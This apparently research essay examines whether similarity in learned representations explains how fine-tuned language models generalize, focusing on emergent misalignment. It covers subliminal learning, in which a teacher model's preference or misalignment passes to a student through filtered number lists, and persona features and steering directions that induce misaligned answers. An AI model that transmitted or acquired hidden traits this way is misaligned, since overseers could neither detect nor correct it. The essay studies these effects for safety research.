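A developer might hope that if a proxy and a target both perform well, they must represent inputs in much the same way. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, show that this doesn't follow. They trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples of the same problem. For a simple linear network with more training examples than input dimensions, they derived the correlation between the two learned representations,

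ρ = s / (s + 1/(α − 1)),

where s is the strength of the true pattern relative to the noise in the training answers, and α is the number of training examples per input dimension.

With two examples per dimension, the correlation is 0.83 when s is 5 and 0.5 when s is 1. Yet in Umar and Laio's experiments, networks with different values of s had the same error on new inputs in this range. When s is 5, the correlation falls to 0.33 with 1.1 examples per dimension, and to zero as α, the number of examples per dimension, approaches 1. At that point the network has just enough freedom to fit all the noise in its data, and two networks that learned from the same true pattern have unrelated representations.

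When there were fewer examples than dimensions, a stronger pattern could make the networks more alike and their predictions worse. Umar and Laio found broadly the same behaviour in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels randomly changed. The networks agreed least near the point where they could just fit their training data, and agreed less as the share of random labels rose.

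A small language model may still be a good proxy for a large one, but their test scores are not enough to establish that they agree. A proxy could also disagree with its target just because it was trained on too little data or on noisy data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A proxy should do badly at predicting subliminal learning. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls produced lists of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. Lists of numbers have no obvious similarity to questions about favourite animals, so a developer who measured similarity in some other model would probably expect no effect.

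A linear model shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's be w + Δ, where Δ is the change that gave the teacher its preference. For an input x, the teacher's answer exceeds the student's by Δ · x, so a training step of size η changes the student's weights by η(Δ · x)x. The dot product of this change with Δ is η(Δ · x)², which is never negative. The step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher's preference on any input, and it usually moves the student closer. If the student starts from different weights w′, the difference between the answers also includes (w − w′) · x, which may be positive or negative, so the step can move the student away from the teacher's preference.

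Later work shows that transfer doesn't require models to start from the same weights, although Cloud and colleagues found none between models that started from different ones. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, using two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The second column below gives the share of students that exceeded every control. The third gives the median increase in probability among those students, in percentage points.

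| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Results were weakest when the student's initial weights and data order both differed from the teacher's, but even then 5,010 students exceeded every control, and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. The effect was still far smaller than in students that started as the same model as the teacher, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that it damaged the student's language ability. A developer who tested the numbers on a different model could easily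 conclude that they were almost harmless.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference. A preference corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and part of that direction is specific to the model. That part affects how the model writes unrelated text such as numbers, so a different model can learn much less from that text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also concludes that the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, but it reports decent evidence of transfer between different base models.

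The advantage of a shared model is less clear when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models trained this way, and in 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different model had more effect than one made from the student's own base model. But the student also sees the teacher's probabilities for animal names, so the data are not entirely unrelated to the preference. When the researchers removed the animal names from one such experiment, the transfer from a smaller to a larger Pythia model almost disappeared.

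The Pythia model with 160 million weights passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but it picked up little from any of them. A developer who used it as a stand-in for a larger student might therefore miss a preference that the larger student would pick up.

Subliminal learning is also a problem for explanations based on similarity to the training data, even when researchers measure that similarity in the right model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained students from the same starting model as a misaligned teacher. They kept the teacher fixed and changed the training prompts, in one case to mathematics problems. The prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most. If we predicted the student's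 behaviour from distance to the training prompts, we would look for harmful answers to questions like the mathematics problems, but the teacher's behaviour would be a better guide.

### Two runs of the same training

Even a second copy of the target, with the same design and the same data, can fail as a proxy. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of a small output layer.

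Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new examples similar to their training data. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs that use the same words in a different arrangement. In some pairs the subject and object are swapped, so that one sentence doesn't imply the other, as with "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The lowest-scoring copies had apparently learned to label a sentence as implied whenever all its words appear in the other one.

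Because all 100 copies had the same base model and the same training examples, any distance measured in that base model or in a separate proxy is the same for all of them. Such a distance can't be used to predict that one copy will get these sentences right and another will get them wrong. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the copies that generalized well and the copies that relied on shared words had ended up in separate regions of low training error, so the random choices had led them to different solutions.

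Newer models show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a language model six times to transcribe speech, changing only the random seed. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on a collection of unfamiliar ones. The version with the fewest errors on familiar speech had the most on unfamiliar speech. With a larger model and three seeds, the largest differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

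Small models may be especially unreliable in this respect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in their seeds. Early in training, the models' predictions quickly became more alike, then sharply diverged. The predictions of larger models slowly became more alike again, but those of smaller models never did. Predictions also converged more reliably for common words than for rare ones.

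A developer can partly address this by training several proxies with different seeds. If they all place the Python request near the frozen-program request, the prediction is reasonably safe from this problem. If half of them place it near the poisoning request, the developer can predict only that the target could go either way. The target's behaviour depends partly on its own seed, and measuring the proxies more carefully won't reveal that seed's effect.

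### "They only agree because they share a bias"

A critic might say that a proxy predicts its target only because the two share an inductive bias. They have similar designs and learn from similar text by similar methods, so they generalize in similar ways. On this view, similarity in the proxy is another result of that bias and doesn't help defend the learned-similarity account.

The critic is probably right that much of the agreement comes from shared training data and tasks. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks and varied how much their data and tasks overlapped. In one experiment, both networks saw the same images, each with a coloured shape and a digit. Their tasks ranged from no overlap, where one network named the shape and the other the digit, to full overlap, where both named the shape,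 the digit and the colour. In nearly all of their experiments, networks had more similar representations when their tasks or training data overlapped more. Overlap in both had the strongest effect.

But the objection requires dropping premise 4. If the proxy and the target share an inductive bias, a researcher can discover that bias by studying the proxy, without waiting for the target to generalize. Suppose two people run kernel regression on different computers with the same kernel and the same data. Their predictions agree only because the kernel is the same, but anyone who works out the kernel from the first computer can still predict the second computer's output.

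A better objection is that two models can agree for reasons unrelated to what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that representations were more similar between randomly initialized models than between trained ones. A proxy could therefore get a high agreement score just because it has the same kind of architecture as the target. To rule this out, a researcher should check whether the trained proxy predicts the target's behaviour better than an untrained copy of the proxy does.

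The same paper found that the agreement between trained models was concentrated in the layers before the models settle on an answer, and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Two models might therefore represent a request almost identically but respond differently because their later layers use the representation differently.

The remaining question is whether a given proxy shares enough of the target's bias, which a researcher can test on earlier models and on requests that are safe to try. One could, for example, repeat Li, Dai and colleagues' experiment on emergent misalignment with distances measured in a model of 1 billion weights and harm scores from a model of 32 billion. If the small model's distances predicted harm about as well as the large model's own distances did, there would be some reason to use them for a larger model that nobody had trained yet.

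## Whether a similarity that predicts also explains

A prompt's similarity to the training data, measured in the base model, might correctly predict whether the prompt will get a harmful answer after fine-tuning and still not explain the harm. The cause might be something else that varies with similarity, such as how open-ended the prompt is. Or "similar" might just be another name for the network's tendency to treat two inputs alike.

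### Opium's power to cause sleep

Saying that the network refuses the Python request because it represents that request as similar to the poisoning request could merely rename what it is meant to explain. Philosophers call this kind of explanation a "dormitive virtue", after Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, a power to make people sleep.

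Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* describes philosophers' objections to the student's answer that opium causes sleep because it has the power to do so. If having the power just means reliably causing sleep, the answer is circular. If the power is something more, nobody has said what, and the answer is mysterious. The power also seems redundant as a cause, because opium contains morphine, which causes sleep by binding to receptors in the brain. In the seventeenth century, Malebranche complained that philosophers gave fire a separate power for each of its effects, such as drying and hardening things. Someone could just as easily posit a new similarity in a network for every generalization it makes.

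Powers like these are dispositions, which an object can have without ever showing them. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. A network's tendency to answer two requests alike is a disposition, because the network has it even if nobody sends the requests. The network's activations for a request are not a disposition. Anyone with the weights can compute them, and a network with different later layers could produce the same activations but answer differently. An explanation that cites activations is therefore neither circular nor mysterious. It becomes circular if the researcher uses the network's output as the representation.

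The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that even the student's answer has some content. For Lewis, explaining an event means giving information about its causes, and ruling out a possible cause counts as information. The student's answer rules out the possibility that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give a real sleeping drug to everyone who takes it. Similarly, a chatbot might refuse the Python request because a separate filter blocks every message containing "kill" before it reaches the model. Attributing the refusal to the model's representation rules this out, and could be wrong.

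It is harder to say whether a disposition can cause anything. Lewis imagines two men who are immune to smallpox, Walt because he has antibodies and Milt because his body is ready to make them. If immunity is whatever protects each man, it is a cause, but a different one in each. If it is the general fact of having some protection, both men share it, but Lewis thinks such a fact is too abstract to cause anything. The same choice arises for two models that both represent the requests as similar, but with quite different activations. Lewis argues that we don't have to choose, because both views agree that Walt has antibodies and that there is no second event in his body called immunity.

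Training the network on the poisoning request changed the weights that act on that request's activations, so that they produce a refusal. If the Python request produces much the same activations, the changed weights will push its answer towards a refusal too. The cosine estimates how much of the earlier change carries over, but it isn't a step in the process that produces the answer. The estimate is good only if the cosine counts each part of the activations about as heavily as the later layers do.

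### Strong features and important features

The cosine can give a feature far too little weight. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one that depends on a simple weighted sum and a hard one that doesn't. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs and computed both answers from its last hidden layer in the same way. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in that layer's activations, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

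Suppose the easy feature sets the first number in a representation to 3 or −3, and the hard feature sets the second number to 1 or −1. The training data include inputs at (3, −1) and (−3, 1), and we want to predict the network's answers for a new input at (3, 1). Its cosines with the two training inputs are 0.8 and −0.8, so the recipe predicts the same answers as for (3, −1). This is right for the easy feature but wrong for the hard one. Rescaling the numbers to the same size doesn't help, because both cosines are then 0. To predict the answer for the hard feature, we would have to know that the network uses only the second number for it.

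Lampinen and colleagues traced much of the imbalance to the order of learning, since the features a network learns first tend to dominate its representation. Training the network on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. They also found that a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained on only the easy feature, and very different from one trained on only the hard feature. A developer who used this kind of comparison to choose a proxy could therefore pick one that had never learned the feature that mattered.

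The choice of measure causes a related problem when researchers compare networks with brains. Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that correlation and straight-line distance pick out different mechanisms, and that researchers have no agreed way to decide which is relevant to recognizing objects. In Li and colleagues' experiment, cosine and straight-line distance gave opposite predictions for Gemma. Cosine's success is some evidence that the directions of the activations matter more than their lengths, but it doesn't show that the later layers use those directions.

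The obvious test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Lampinen and colleagues agree that this is stronger evidence, but they note that researchers usually intervene on features they found with the same biased methods, and so may never test the weak ones. They add that a strong intervention can mask other causes, making one mechanism look like the only one.

In principle, a representation could reveal almost nothing about the computation. For example, homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the intermediate numbers look meaningless to anyone without the key. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that trained networks work this way, and they think studying representations is still useful because the features that stand out do affect behaviour. The risk for the learned-similarity account is that a distinction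 can control a network's answer while barely affecting the cosine similarity between representations.

### Comparing circuits as well as representations

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) compared the computations inside networks as well as the representations. CLIP models learn to match images with captions. To classify a picture, a CLIP model compares its final representation of the picture with its representations of captions such as "an image of a dog", and picks the closest caption. Kempf and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, but not on sketches of dogs, would recognize a sketch of a dog.

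The study trained models on different mixtures of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles from the Quickdraw collection, keeping the datasets similar in size. It then tested every model on the same classes of sketch.

| Training images | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
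| Photographs and all other styles except sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, all other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

A variety of styles helped, but sketches of other classes didn't. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes they had been shown as sketches in training. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of things that weren't among the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2 to 27.1 per cent for models trained without the other styles, and from 28.1 to 36.9 per cent for models trained with them. A sketch of a dog resembles a sketch of a cat in style and a photograph of a dog in subject, and the models seem to have relied too much on style.

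Doodles were the hardest style. A model trained on all the styles correctly classified 50.7 per cent of doodles from classes it had seen drawn as doodles, but only 1.7 per cent of doodles from other classes. Its final representations of doodles formed a separate cluster, perhaps because many captions named the style. When Kempf and colleagues removed the style from the captions, the representations of doodles mixed with those of the other images, but accuracy on doodles from the other classes fell to 0.7 per cent.

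Kempf and colleagues therefore looked at the earlier layers. For each class in each style, they found the neurons that most affected the model's prediction, then the earlier neurons that most influenced those. These neurons and the connections between them form a *circuit*. On a measure of how alike two circuits are, doodles scored 0.218 and the other styles scored 0.268. Doodles also shared fewer important neurons with other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model must share enough of its intermediate features and circuits between styles to generalize.

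This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only one style failed in this way, and its middle-layer representations were also less similar to those of other styles, so the comparison can't show that circuits matter separately from representations. Nobody changed the circuits to see whether accuracy improved. The failure of the final representations also doesn't count much against the learned-similarity account, because the representations of two styles can overlap overall without doodles of dogs lying near photographs of dogs. A CLIP model that misclassifies a doodle must represent it as closer to the wrong caption than to the right one, so measuring similarity for each doodle might have predicted the errors.

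### Is misalignment broad because it is easier to learn?

Emergent misalignment has at least two explanations besides similarity to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by Soligo and colleagues, explains it by inductive bias. A model could fit bad medical advice by becoming harmful only about medicine or by becoming harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues measured both solutions and found the general one more efficient, meaning that it fits the training data better for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, meaning that small disturbances to the model worsen the fit less. Training therefore tends to find the general solution.

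A linear model shows how efficiency can depend on similarity. Suppose a model represents medical requests as (3, 1) and all others as (3, −1), so the two have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The harm in an answer is the dot product of the request's representation and two weights, which start at zero. Fine-tuning must raise the harm for medical requests to 1. The weights (1/3, 0) do this but make every answer equally harmful. The weights (1/6, 1/2) do it while keeping other answers harmless, but this narrow solution requires a bigger change from zero, with a squared length of 0.28 instead of 0.11.

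If the representations were (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, the narrow solution would be the smaller change, with a squared length of 0.5 instead of 1. In this model, similarity and inductive bias are therefore two descriptions of the same fact, as they are in kernel regression when the kernel also serves as a prior belief. A large model may not be so simple, but explaining generalization by efficiency doesn't necessarily compete with explaining it by similarity.

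Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative solutions by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning. They found none that fitted the training data as well and was much less harmful on other questions. This somewhat supports the idea that narrow solutions are hard to reach, although they acknowledge that their training runs may never have reached a meaningfully different solution.

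### Is it a persona?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that a model learns many personas, or kinds of character, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give such advice, because this makes the fine-tuning answers more probable. The model then also shows those personas' other habits.

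To find these personas in GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, and tested them by adding them to the original model's activations or subtracting them from a misaligned model's. The most effective feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

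"Toxic persona" would be a circular explanation if it meant only "whatever makes the model toxic". But the feature also responds to text that people wrote long before the fine-tuning, and changing its activity changes the model's behaviour. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, though the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

Wang and colleagues also undid the misalignment with just 120 examples of secure code, which makes sense if fine-tuning had only strengthened an existing persona. But *An Emergent Mirage* traced similarly quick recoveries in its own experiments largely to differences in the length of the training responses, so a fast recovery is weak evidence for a persona.

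*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a more demanding test, because the suspected cause was identified before any fine-tuning. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and extracted the main directions in which the activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

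This is strong evidence that the directions can cause misalignment. It is less clear that fine-tuning needs them specifically for its broad effects, because the model without them also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The experiment also covers only one model.

### Distance without fine-tuning

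Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They reason that if fine-tuning simply gives a model an evil persona, the model should behave like one prompted to adopt such a persona. They therefore compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models under two kinds of prompt. One was an instruction to be evil, and the other contained eight evil answers to other questions as examples. The table gives the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure code for 2,000 user requests.

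| Model | Fine-tuned | Evil instruction | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

Only fine-tuning produced a clear negative correlation in every model. With the evil instruction, the correlation averaged −0.08 but varied widely between models. In Gemma, requests further from the code got more harmful answers, while in Olmo the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The distance pattern therefore doesn't distinguish fine-tuning from an evil instruction in Olmo.

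The column for the eight examples is also easy to misread. Those examples weren't insecure code, so the learned-similarity account gives no reason to expect harm to fall with distance from the code. If models generalize from examples in a prompt as they do from training data, the relevant distance is from the examples. The examples were answers to general questions, so requests far from the code may well be close to them, which could produce a positive correlation between harm and distance from the code. Li and colleagues could test this with the activations and harm scores they already have, plus the activations for the eight questions.

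A second experiment is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. In Li and colleagues' test, an Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 1.3 per cent when they removed the misalignment direction extracted from that model, but rose to 15.3 per cent when they instead removed the direction extracted from an Olmo model fine-tuned on insecure code. If both kinds of fine-tuning had strengthened the same persona, and the directions had captured it, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

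These results count against the idea that fine-tuning switches on one evil character equally for every prompt, but Wang and colleagues don't claim this. They found several persona features, in combinations that varied with the training data. A model could also easily express a persona more on some prompts than on others.

### Different questions about the same behaviour

Each explanation predicts something the others don't. Similarity predicts which prompts will get the most harmful answers, and that changing the format of the training data will change which prompts these are. Efficiency predicts that a model will become broadly harmful unless its developers add pressure to keep the change narrow, but it doesn't rank prompts by how harmful the answers will be.

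Personas predict what kind of harm will appear. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and that a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in the first group. Distance from the training prompts couldn't have predicted this difference, since the prompts were the same and only the answers differed.

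The similarity and persona explanations would conflict if a persona feature became equally active on all prompts after fine-tuning but harm still fell with distance. Something other than the persona would then have to explain which prompts lead to harm. If the feature's activity also fell with distance, similarity could explain which prompts activate the persona, and the persona could explain how the model responds to them. A researcher could check by measuring the feature's activity on Li and colleagues' prompts before and after fine-tuning.

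Lewis's account of "why" questions helps explain how several answers can be right. If someone asked him why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he could answer that Monash University had invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't answer the question, because it would have been a cause of visiting the other places too. Taylor notes that even the dormitive virtue is more acceptable as an explanation in a comparison, as when we say that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because only Laura took something with the power to cause sleep.

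Suppose a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gives a harmful answer about headaches and an accurate translation. Similarity to the training data explains the difference if the headache question activates the parts of the representation that fine-tuning changed and the translation request doesn't. The efficiency of the general solution doesn't explain it, because the same fine-tuning produced both answers. Whether similarity is an adequate explanation depends partly on who is asking. A developer choosing training data may need to know only which prompts are at risk, while someone trying to repair the model needs to know which later computations turn the activations into a harmful answer.

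None of this explains why the model represents headaches as closer to its training data than translation is. Similarity can still explain the generalization, just as a bald tyre can explain a car crash even if nobody knows why the tyre was bald. But how earlier training shaped the representation remains an open question.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) offer part of an answer for personas in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified features that control emergent misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the text most connected with those features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm. These stories are a plausible source of the features, but the search can't show that they caused them. Testing that would require training a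 model without the stories and checking whether the features still appeared.
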